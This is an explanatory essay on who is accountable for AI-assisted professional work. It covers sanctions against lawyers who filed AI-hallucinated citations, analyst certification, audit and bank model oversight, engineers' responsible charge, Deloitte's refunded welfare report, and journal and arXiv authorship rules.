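Flycatcher, a toy company, sued a group of sellers for trademark infringement. In June 2025 Steven Feldman, the lawyer for Affable Avenue, one of the sellers, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the case. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, found that at least thirteen of the cases cited in the brief did not exist and that eight real ones did not contain the words Feldman had quoted.

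As Judge Katherine Polk Failla describes in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, MacMull then e-mailed Feldman and gave him until the next day to tell the court. Feldman replied that he could not verify some citations because he had given up an expensive research subscription, and asked MacMull to check the corrected brief for him. He then falsely claimed to have told the court already. MacMull wrote to the judge himself.

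Failla ordered Feldman to explain why she should not punish him. His answer compared lawyers to the scribes of the ancient king Ashurbanipal and quoted a sentence as if it came from *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 ruling that first made ChatGPT's invented cases famous. The sentence actually came from an article about the ruling. In August, while he waited for his hearing, Feldman submitted another brief that cited another nonexistent case, although earlier filings, including one of his own, had cited the right one.

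At the hearing he testified that he had found cases through Google and vLex, a research service with AI features, and had then put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He had never checked the citations himself. He suggested that the software had introduced the errors. When Failla said that a quarter of his cases were hallucinations, he corrected the figure to "Fourteen out of 60".

Failla did not believe most of this account, and concluded that AI had invented the cases from the start. She added that even if it were all true, Feldman had broken Rule 11 by submitting cases that he had not read. He had already told MacMull that his tools could not verify citations to Westlaw, the main commercial database, so his three automated checks could not have confirmed those citations.

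She weighed the five factors that courts in her circuit consider before ending a case as a punishment: bad faith, harm to others, whether there is a pattern of misconduct, whether the lawyer corrected it, and whether he is likely to repeat it. She found that all five weighed against him. On 5 February 2026 she struck out Affable's papers and entered default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its defences. The court will set damages later.

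The penalty therefore fell hardest on the client, although nothing in the opinion suggests that Affable knew how its lawyer worked. Rule 11 does not even allow a court to fine a represented client for its lawyer's bad legal arguments. Failla relied on the rule, her inherent powers and the principle that a party is bound by what its lawyer does. Affable's remaining remedy is presumably to sue Feldman for malpractice, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026).

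On 9 October, Failla ordered Feldman himself to pay $38,877.59 within 30 days. MacMull had asked for $43,086.59 for the time he spent on the false citations. Feldman argued that the work had been unnecessary, and Failla answered that courts depend on lawyers to report such citations. She cut the fees by ten per cent, mainly because Feldman practised alone and had limited means, as Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports.

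### Why some lawyers only get a warning

A week before that fee award, Judge Margo Brodie decided *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a defamation case in Brooklyn. A defence lawyer had cited a case invented by an AI tool without checking it. Brodie held that he had violated Rule 11, but he paid nothing. A magistrate judge, a junior judge who handles much of the preliminary work, had already chosen to warn him, and Brodie had to decide only whether that choice was clearly wrong. She added that the magistrate judge could well have punished him, according to Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026).

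In *Dec v. Mullin*, an immigration appeal that the Seventh Circuit in Chicago decided on 30 March 2026, the opening brief cited two cases and a quotation that did not exist. The lawyer denied using AI and said she had presumably pasted the passage from an old brief that she could no longer find. According to FindLaw's *Dec v. Mullin*, the judges did no more than admonish her because the errors were few and mostly supported an undisputed point, she apologised sincerely, and they found her denial plausible.

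The same court was harsher in *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, another immigration appeal. It sanctioned a lawyer after about half the cases in the brief turned out not to exist or to be falsely labeled as Seventh Circuit decisions, according to Municipal Minute's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026). The court's judges disagreed over sanctions in a bankruptcy appeal described in UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*. The majority only urged the lawyer to take care, while Judge Hamilton, dissenting, counted an "astonishing number" of bad citations and wanted sanctions.

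The lawyers in all these cases filed what they had not checked, but what they did next explains much of the difference in their penalties. The Fifth Circuit fined the lawyer in *Fletcher v. Experian* $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less had she been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and said an early admission might have led to a lesser penalty. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* the lawyers' side deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly established, which the judge called a cover-up. That case produced the largest sum against a US lawyer that Vaquill found, $110,204.38.

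The number of fakes and any earlier warnings also matter. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the bar, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each and made them pay double costs and their opponents' fees, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyers Citing Nonexistent Cases Ordered to Pay Opponents' Attorney Fees, Double Costs* (2026) reports. Nearly every factor counted against Feldman, who had filed many fake citations, been warned repeatedly and given answers that the judge did not believe.

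This is defensible if the aim is deterrence, since a lawyer who owns up at once probably needs less deterring. But it makes the penalty a poor guide to how badly someone failed to check. The *Mercante* lawyer escaped partly because of the order in which two judges saw his case.

### Answering for a colleague's work

Several people often work on a brief, and the person who signs it may have done none of the work. In the LiveVideo litigation in New York, a lawyer let other people use his login to file papers that he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One brief still contained a chatbot's remark, "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". According to the National Law Review, the judges treated the AI drafting mainly as evidence that he had abandoned his duty. The penalties in 2025 were $10,000, a referral to the court's disciplinary committee and an order restricting further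 motions. After more motions with hallucinated cases, Judge Ho awarded the defendants $85,056 in June 2026 and referred the lawyer again.

Local counsel face a milder version of the problem. A lawyer from another state usually needs a local colleague to bring her into a case, and that colleague may see a brief only hours before the deadline. In one case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the local lawyer swore to remain responsible for his New York colleague's filings and to keep signing them. A Delaware judge has since found that three lawyers broke the professional rules over false citations, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the local lawyer said that he had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. Receiving it late didn't excuse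 him from the duty to check it, though it may have helped him avoid a fine.

Rule 11 normally makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations. In June 2026, a New York state appeals court fined a lawyer $8,000 and his firm $2,500, according to Mealey's *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (2026). Supervisors must also be competent to supervise. The New York State Bar Association describes a junior lawyer who filed an AI-generated brief without checking it, under a senior lawyer who said he did not know how to use AI. Both lawyers and their firm had violated the rule on competence.

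On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a well-known Wall Street firm with ample staff and money, filed an emergency motion containing fabricated and misquoted authorities in the US part of the Prince Group insolvency. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, noticed the errors. Nine days after the filing, the partner Andrew Dietderich wrote to the judge to apologise. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the firm had policies and compulsory training on AI, but its lawyers had not followed its procedures. The firm then listed the mistakes in a schedule and reviewed all its other filings in the matter again, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). The lawyers in *Fletcher*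 and *Lnu* had failed to respond in this way.

### Checking the other side's brief

The judges in *Dec* also said it gave them pause, "albeit to a lesser degree", that the government's lawyers had failed to catch the false citations. Rule 11 does not explain this remark, since lawyers do not certify their opponents' briefs. Judges are asking opposing lawyers to check citations because the lawyers who file them have proved unreliable.

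The ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes how failing to notice an opponent's fabrications can hurt a lawyer's own side. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined the offending lawyer $10,000 but refused to award legal fees to the other side, which had not noticed the fakes until the court did. In a dispute over a pet dog, one lawyer cited two invented cases in a letter, and the opposing lawyer copied them into a draft order, which the trial judge adopted. When the opposing lawyer's client appealed, the appeals court agreed that relying on fake law was an error but still ruled against him, because his own lawyer had put the cases in the order.

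Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, calls it a "slippery slope" to punish lawyers whose own filings are accurate. His concern is reasonable when the punishment is a fine. Refusing a benefit is easier to justify, because a lawyer who had read the cases cited against her client, as she should, would have found that they did not exist.

### England and Brazil

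In England, which has no equivalent of Rule 11, the duty not to mislead the court comes from professional codes and the judges' own power over lawyers. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), a barrister had relied on five fake cases in a housing claim. The High Court held that her conduct was serious enough to justify contempt proceedings, but decided not to start them and referred her to her regulator. In November 2025 the Upper Tribunal did the same to a lawyer in an immigration case, *Munir*, over one invented authority and four misdescribed ones, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the main public database on the subject.

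The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or similar problems. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) describes several. In a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had made up and attributed to a senior judge. In another case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for a victim statement that would make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement that way. Better checking would not have solved this, because the requirement that a witness statement be the witness's own is closer to a contribution requirement than a review requirement.

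In April 2023, before *Mata*, Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer for a submission that included a fable he had written with ChatGPT. The court objected that his intervention was hopeless and frivolous, so the fine did not depend on whether the fable was accurate.

### What the count leaves out

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, maintains the database. It held an estimated 712 decisions from around the world at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). On 10 October 2026 it held 2,184. In the copy Vaquill downloaded two days later, 885 of the 1,492 American entries involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers. Entries for US lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

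Each entry is a decision, and only 116 of the 587 entries for lawyers record a professional sanction. Many others record a warning. Charlotin includes a case only if a court or tribunal discussed AI use in more than a passing reference and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions that he calls judgement calls. The count therefore omits fakes that nobody noticed, that the parties settled between themselves, or that a judge ignored, and it would include an error like Sullivan & Cromwell's only if the judge wrote about it.

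It also does not give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Use is rising quickly. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 per cent of summer trainees at law firms said that they used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. Judges have also learned to look for fakes. For both reasons, more entries do not prove that the average lawyer has become more careless.

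Other counts differ. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that by early June 2026 Charlotin had counted 1,058 American cases, while the commercial databases Lexis and Westlaw had flagged 889 and 797 respectively. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), a barrister's list, reached 100 cases in October, but it covers the whole United Kingdom and includes suspected cases.

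### Why sanctions have not stopped it

Most of the people in the American entries represent themselves, so they have no licence to lose and professional training will not reach them. Rule 11 still applies to them, but they often can't afford a lawyer or a fine, and many use a chatbot because it is the only help they can get.

The usual penalty for lawyers is small. Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among the entries that give a sum, about five hours' work at the $575 an hour that Failla allowed MacMull. A lawyer who saves a day on every brief and expects to be caught rarely or never may gain more than the fines cost. Bad publicity and lost clients can cost far more than the fine, but they deter only lawyers who think about them in advance.

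Many lawyers apparently don't check what they sign. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases up to October 2025 that involved lawyers. Ninety per cent of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Small practices dominate the profession anyway, so this does not show that their lawyers are more careless, but they have less time and fewer colleagues to catch a mistake. Often the lawyer had not understood that the tool could invent cases, and even a severe penalty cannot deter someone who doesn't know she is taking the risk. In Feldman's case and in LiveVideo, the misconduct continued after explicit warnings and penalties.

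Some courts now ask for a promise in addition to the signature. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules so that filers must verify in each filing that the cited authorities exist and are accurate. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate about AI but decided against it. Such certificates mostly repeat what lawyers already promise by signing. They may alert a lawyer who has never heard of hallucinations, but Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to sign and then file fake cases anyway, and at least one American lawyer has done so.

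Changing the task looks more promising. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) reports a proposal by Shay Elbaum that anyone who cites an unpublished case should attach a copy. Looking for the copy would expose most fakes before filing, but not all. The lawyers in *Mata* handed over copies of their cases when challenged, and ChatGPT had written those too. Free Law Project, the non-profit organisation for which Hicks writes, offers free tools that check citations against real court records, and a clerk could run them on every brief the day it arrives.

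Judges need the same help because Rule 11 does not bind them. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit took a Mississippi case away from a federal judge whose order contained an invented precedent and made-up quotations from a statute. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law clerk had used AI, and the judge had called the errors "clerical".

Automatic checks find cases that don't exist. They are much less help when a brief misdescribes a real case, so somebody still has to read the case. If AI tools stop inventing cases, these less obvious errors will remain, and with fewer fake cases to go on, judges will find it harder to tell when a lawyer hasn't done the reading.

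## Analysts, auditors, engineers and consultants

A financial analyst who signs a research report at an American broker must believe what it says, while a lawyer who signs a brief promises that her argument has a basis in law but need not believe it. Auditors and engineers make different promises when they sign, and consultants often promise nothing beyond their contract. When AI has done the analysis, a person may be able to make one of these promises honestly but not another.

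### Financial research and the analyst's own view

In 1999 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to look closely at analysts' conflicts of interest. Favourable research could help a broker win investment banking business, and some analysts had reportedly published opinions they did not hold. The SEC responded with Regulation AC, which its *Regulation Analyst Certification* (2003) sets out and explains.

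The rule applies when a broker distributes a research report, meaning a written analysis of a security or its issuer with enough information to support an investment decision. The analyst primarily responsible for the report must certify in it that the views presented accurately reflect her own, and must state whether her pay depends on them. Junior analysts do not have to certify, but a firm cannot avoid the rule by leaving every name off the report. If the responsible analyst cannot certify, the broker may not distribute the report.

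Charles Grom, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, certified a "buy" rating on the retailer Big Lots in March 2012. He privately told colleagues that he had kept the rating to protect his relationship with the company's management, according to the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Analyst Issued Stock Rating Inconsistent With Personal View* (2016). He agreed to a $100,000 penalty and a one-year suspension from the industry to settle the case. The SEC also included the false certification in a wider case against the bank.

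Grom's offence was insincerity, and Regulation AC does not concern where a sincere view came from. If an analyst asks an AI system to value a retailer, reads its reasoning and is persuaded, she believes the conclusion just as she would if a colleague had persuaded her. The view can therefore be her own under the rule, even though an inventor who merely adopts a model's idea may not have conceived it.

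An analyst has to read the whole of an AI-written report before certifying it under the SEC's *Regulation AC*, because the certificate's wording covers "all of the views expressed" in the report, both the supporting analysis and the rating. If the AI writes thirty pages and she reads only the summary, she may sincerely agree with "buy" but have no opinion about the forecast on page 17, and her certificate is then false.

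A harder case is an analyst who reads everything but would have signed "sell" just as readily if the model had recommended it. She believes the rating because she thinks the model is usually right. But investors who want her judgement are getting the model's output. In 2003 the SEC dealt with an older version of this problem, when brokers pointed out that reports from quantitative models might not reflect any analyst's views. It allowed a firm to certify that a report's views accurately reflect the firm's model if the report identifies no analyst. However, if the firm ties an analyst's pay to the model's performance, she must certify the report herself, because the SEC regards the model's design as an expression of her subjective views.

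That reasoning fits an analyst who built the model, but not one who types a question into a general-purpose system that another company trained, because the system's design reflects none of her judgment. The firm's certificate would not help much either, because a statement that a report accurately reflects a chatbot's output would be true even if the output were nonsense.

Proof is also harder to find. Investigators had Grom's private messages, which contradicted his report, but an analyst who never formed an opinion has none for her report to contradict. The best evidence would be her prompts, the drafts and the changes she made. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, already requires brokers to supervise their staff and keep records. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists practices that FINRA describes for generative AI, including logs of prompts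 and outputs, a record of which model version a firm used and when, and regular human checks for errors and bias. DLA Piper (2025) reads FINRA as expecting some human oversight, modified quality testing or both, so a broker could replace some human review with testing. IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* reports that Steve Randich, FINRA's technology chief, told a conference that AI does not change firms' supervisory obligations and that firms need people accountable for the results.

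### Auditors and the invoices nobody read

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company has presented its accounts fairly. US law requires listed companies to obtain this opinion every year. The audit firm signs it, and a public filing names the engagement partner, who leads the audit. In Britain, the partner signs the opinion in their own name.

The partner in charge of an audit must supervise the team and review its work with due professional care. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, clarified this duty in amendments published in the Federal Register (2024). The amendments also cut the time for completing the audit file from 45 days to 14, leaving less time to tidy up the record afterwards. An experienced auditor with no connection to the audit must be able to tell from the file what the team did, who did it, and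 who reviewed it and when. PCAOB inspectors examine selected files, and the board can fine a firm or bar a partner from auditing listed companies.

Suppose an audit team used to examine a few hundred of a company's two million invoices. Now an AI system reads them all and flags 300 as suspicious, and the team investigates those. This is probably better than the old sample, but the audit opinion now also depends on the system having been right to pass the other 1,999,700, which nobody read. The partner needs some reason to think that the system would have flagged a bad invoice. CalCPA, the California accountants' society, warns that an AI-generated exception report is not sufficient audit evidence on its own.

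The team could draw a random sample from the invoices that the system passed. If it checks 300 and finds no errors, it can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in a hundred is wrong (the usual approximation for this limit is three divided by the sample size). One per cent of two million is still 20,000 invoices. The partner is responsible for judging whether that is acceptable, which depends on how large the invoices are and whether the errors could be fraud.

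PCAOB officials have so far mostly restated existing duties. One told Accounting Today that scepticism, judgement, supervision and review "remain as fundamental as ever". In December 2025 the acting chair, George Botic, said that AI could reduce the risk of missing irregularities but could also erode qualities essential to an effective auditor, according to the New York accountants' society (NYSSCPA, 2025). A month earlier another board member, Christina Ho, said that the PCAOB was falling behind and that firms needed clear guidance on validating models and documenting their use, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the board had received dozens of comment letters urging its new leadership to put AI near the top of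 its agenda.

The PCAOB has no standard or staff guidance specific to AI, according to Fieldguide, a company that sells software to auditors. Its 2024 amendments on technology-assisted analysis do not mention AI, but they cover AI tools that process large volumes of electronic data. The amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for most companies they will first affect the audit of the 2026 accounts. Until the board says more, audit firms will learn what it accepts partly from inspectors' criticisms of finished audits. This is a reasonable way to identify gross failures, but a poor way to learn how many of the invoices passed by an AI tool a team should check.

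### Banks and independent challenge

A partner who reviews her own team's work has some incentive to be satisfied with it. Bank supervisors have long wanted people without that incentive to review models. Under this principle, called effective challenge, people who did not build a model should examine it critically and be able to get it changed.

Suppose a bank's analysts build a model that estimates how many borrowers will default. Separate validators check whether its assumptions make sense, run it on other data, and later compare its estimates with what happened. If the model predicted that 2 per cent of borrowers would default and 4 per cent did, the validators can demand a correction or restrict its use. This works only if the validators know enough to find the fault, their pay doesn't depend on approving the model, and managers listen to them.

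The US supervisors set out this approach in their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) withdrew and replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises the new version, which still covers validation, monitoring and governance. The new version also still emphasises "effective independent challenge", according to a summary of the FDIC's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

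But the agencies say that it sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for not following it. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They leave out generative AI and AI agents because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". They plan to ask for public comment on how banks use them.

The guidance covers a bank's statistical model of defaults but not the language model that drafts the memo recommending a loan. Supervisors can still act against unsafe banking in general, and a careful bank will test both systems. The agencies' reason for this exclusion justifies not prescribing particular tests, which might soon be out of date. It is a weaker reason to omit the principle that someone other than the developer should try to find a model's faults, because independent testing is more useful for a new technology than for an old one.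 Other laws also apply when a language model decides whether a person gets credit.

### Engineers and responsible charge

In the United States, state boards license engineers, and state law generally requires a licensed engineer's seal on the plans for a building or bridge before construction. An engineer may seal only work done under her "responsible charge". *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, from the National Society of Professional Engineers, quotes the society's definition of this as active engagement "from conception to completion". Under this definition, reviewing drawings after someone else has finished them is not enough, whereas a lawyer may adopt a finished brief once she has checked it.

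The NSPE's ethics board applied the definition to a hypothetical engineer who uses unfamiliar AI software for a report on a groundwater contaminant and for plans to change groundwater infrastructure. He checks the report thoroughly against journal articles, but looks over the plans quickly, adjusts them and seals them. The client finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features that local regulations require. The board accepted his checking of the report, though it faulted him for uploading the client's data without permission and for leaving out technical citations. It held that sealing the plans was unethical because he had not kept responsible charge.

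The board's treatment of the report is hard to reconcile with its own definition. The engineer gathered the material and wrote the prompts, but he did most of his careful work after the AI had finished the draft, so he was mainly reviewing something already prepared. The board seems to have considered a good review enough for a text, but it wanted more for a design. It compared the AI to an intern and said the engineer should set guidelines and constraints for it, and should challenge and understand its proposals before accepting them.

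The missing safety features show why an engineer's early involvement matters. Suppose an AI system designs a beam that spans 8 metres and carries 20 kilonewtons per metre. The greatest bending moment, the quantity that tends to snap the beam in the middle, is the load per metre times the span squared, divided by eight:

20 × 8² ÷ 8 = 160 kilonewton-metres.

If the beam can resist 200 kilonewton-metres, it passes, and an engineer can confirm that in a minute. But suppose the client also wants a water tank weighing 60 kilonewtons at mid-span and the AI left it out. The tank adds 60 × 8 ÷ 4 = 120 kilonewton-metres, bringing the total to 280, which is more than the beam can resist. An engineer who listed the loads at the start will notice that the tank is missing, but one who sees only the finished drawing may not, because its calculations are correct.

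State engineering boards differ in how much oversight they expect. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI like any other software, and advises engineers to review its outputs and stay within fields they already know. Guidelines from the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) go much further. The engineer must control all the data that go into the AI, supervise work in progress and be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program".

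In both states, an engineer cannot be in responsible charge of a design if she lacks the training to produce it. An environmental engineer, for example, should not use AI to design a suspension bridge. But a competent engineer might use software that tries a million shapes and finds one she would never have thought of. If she set the loads and limits, can calculate the forces in every part, and can explain, change or reject the design, she seems to be in responsible charge. Read strictly, North Carolina's wording would still forbid her to seal it, and would rule out many of the best designs as AI improves. However, the guidelines elsewhere refer to understanding and replicating "results", so the board may mean only that she must be able to reach the same stresses and deflections with ordinary engineering software. This milder reading would still require the check that protects the public.

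The engineer bears the burden of proving responsible charge, according to staff training slides from the state's transport department, NCDOT (2026). The proof consists of records, including calculations, data inputs and outputs, and validation procedures. Licensing boards can reprimand or fine engineers, or suspend or revoke their licences, whereas the NSPE's ethics board only gives opinions.

The national council of these licensing boards, NCEES, adopted a position statement in 2025 that asks for independent checks of AI outputs before use and urges each board to write its own rules. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) passes the statement on to licensees and adds that it is not law in Idaho. In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's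 board, suggests that investigators of a complaint focus less on whether the engineer used AI than on whether it was the right tool, used properly, under professional oversight and with full acceptance of responsibility. She would have firms use AI first for scheduling and summaries, not for work that needs a seal.

### Consultants and the Deloitte refund

Management consultants need no licence to write a report, so clients rely mostly on the contract and the firm's wish to be hired again for protection. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients, such as pausing their payments. The department published the report in July 2025. It was 237 pages long, according to Fortune (2025), and cost about A$440,000.

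Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that some of the sources in Deloitte's report did not exist. The report cited two invented works by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford a total of a dozen times (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). It also attributed an invented quotation to a Federal Court judgment on an earlier welfare debt scandal, citing paragraphs that the judgment does not contain. The quotation was about the need for evidence before reducing anyone's benefits. Another footnote gave a real article the wrong title, and the academic who complained said that Deloitte had cited the article for a point that is not in it.

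On 22 August the department passed a journalist's questions to Deloitte and asked for an answer the same day. Deloitte apologised and described the errors as poorly transcribed citations. On 2 September it wrote to the Department of Finance, saying it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, objected that Deloitte had never told her department this. Her department had approved AI only for analysing computer code.

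The contract made the last payment conditional on a final report that met "professional quality standards", and Deloitte had also broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. She asked Deloitte to repay that instalment, A$97,587.11 including tax, or roughly 22 per cent of the price, and it agreed. Her claim to the rest was much less obvious, because the contract linked only this payment to the final report's quality.

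Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a review, and the department put a corrected version online on 3 October. The new version removes more than a dozen false references and the invented quotation but keeps every recommendation. It also discloses that AI was used, but according to Deloitte's covering letter, this refers to the approved analysis of computer code. The letter does not mention the tools that Deloitte had blamed for the citations.

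Rudge took the disclosure as a confession that AI had done the core analysis, and concluded that nobody could trust the recommendations. Deloitte attributed the errors to the formatting of references, so his conclusion goes further than the evidence. But Deloitte and the department, which both vouched for the findings, had an interest in saving the report. If Deloitte could remove a dozen references without changing any finding, those references did not support the findings, and a reader of the original could not have known that.

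A lawyer who filed the same citations would have faced a judge, and an engineer who sealed a faulty plan would face a licensing board. No named person at Deloitte answered publicly, and the department released copies of the firm's letters with the signatories' names blacked out. The firm had won almost A$25 million in contracts from the department since 2021, and a spokesman would not say whether the department would hire it again.

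## Scientific papers: authors who can answer for the work

Nobody at Deloitte answered by name for its faulty report. A research paper normally has a byline, so readers know whom to credit and whom to ask when something looks wrong. Journals exclude AI systems from the byline mainly because readers need someone to ask.

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Its *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* excludes chatbots as authors because they can't answer for whether a paper is accurate, honest and original. Excluding them because software contributes too little would be hard to defend now that programs analyse data and find proofs. If a reader notices an impossible figure in a drug trial two years after publication, somebody has to go back to the patient records and either explain the figure or withdraw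 the paper. A model could help with the search, but it has no post or reputation to lose, and its maker may have retired it by then.

### The medical editors' criteria

On ICMJE's recommendation, an author must have done all of these things:

1. contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data;
2. drafted the work, or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content;
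3. approved the version for publication;
4. agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that any question about its accuracy or integrity gets a proper investigation and an answer.

The list requires authors to contribute to the work, review it and take responsibility for it. Anyone who does not meet every requirement belongs in the acknowledgments. Authors should also use the acknowledgments to report any help from AI with the writing, and the methods section to describe any use of AI to collect or analyse data or make figures. They should also explain their use of AI in the cover letter.

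The criteria leave a gap when a model chooses the question, analyses a public data set and writes the paper, and a doctor then checks everything, approves it and vouches for it. Her contribution to the research is doubtful and the model can't be an author, so on a strict reading nobody qualifies. In practice she would probably sign as the author, because interpreting the data counts as a contribution and she can say she did that while checking. Journals will rarely contradict her, since ICMJE leaves it to the authors to decide who qualifies and refers disputes to their institution. Journals therefore rely largely on the authors' word that they meet the contribution criterion. Accountability is easier to test, because any reader can write to the corresponding author with a question.

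ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January, with separate parts for authors, reviewers and editors. Under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, people are "ultimately responsible for reviewing and ensuring the accuracy" of anything that AI helped to generate. This applies to authors and to referees who use a chatbot to draft their reports. ICMJE also raises concerns about confidentiality, which matters most for referees, because pasting an unpublished manuscript into a public chatbot passes it to another company. Editors have to make sure that everyone involved uses AI responsibly. The recommendations are not law, and journals enforce them by refusing or retracting papers.

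### arXiv's one-year ban

Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their papers on the free server arXiv, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators screen submissions but do not referee them, so arXiv depends heavily on authors to check their own work. Under its code of conduct, everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they were produced. On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who ignore this responsibility.

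The penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a language model generated. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) gives Dietterich's examples, which include hallucinated references and remarks that a chatbot left in the text, such as an instruction to replace the figures in a table with real ones. The authors may not post on arXiv for a year, and after that arXiv will take their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that a moderator must flag the paper and a section chair must confirm the evidence before the ban takes effect, and that the authors can appeal.

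In July Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a somewhat milder practice to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and arXiv will require prior peer review only in some cases, typically for three papers.

Dietterich argues that if the authors clearly did not check the AI's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". That seems right for a table of placeholder numbers, but it is too strong for one invented reference among sixty, which a co-author's software may have added the evening before submission. The penalty doesn't depend on that inference, though, because the authors promised to answer for the reference list too.

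The standard of evidence protects honest authors from an arXiv moderator's hunch that a text sounds artificial. But an author who deletes the chatbot's remarks and runs the reference list through a citation checker leaves no evidence that meets it, even if she has read nothing else in the paper.

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban. He cites a study by Zhenyue Zhao and others that found nearly 150,000 hallucinated references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025. They estimate that thousands of manuscripts with such references will appear on arXiv every year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals, and if they pursue only a few, most authors can expect to go unpunished. Software should help more than Richardson allows, since a program can find a reference that doesn't exist, and arXiv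 already uses a detection algorithm. Sigurðsson says such tools go out of date quickly as AI systems improve and users adapt.

Others find a one-year ban too harsh for a first offence. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin defends it as a measure aimed mainly at paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated papers, and points out that legitimate authors can appeal. But an appeal does not help a legitimate author whose colleague really did leave in an invented reference, because arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible. ICMJE's standard of accountability is less strict. A statistician can meet it by making sure that someone investigates a doubtful reference, even if she has not checked every entry herself, whereas arXiv could ban her from posting for a year over a reference she never saw.

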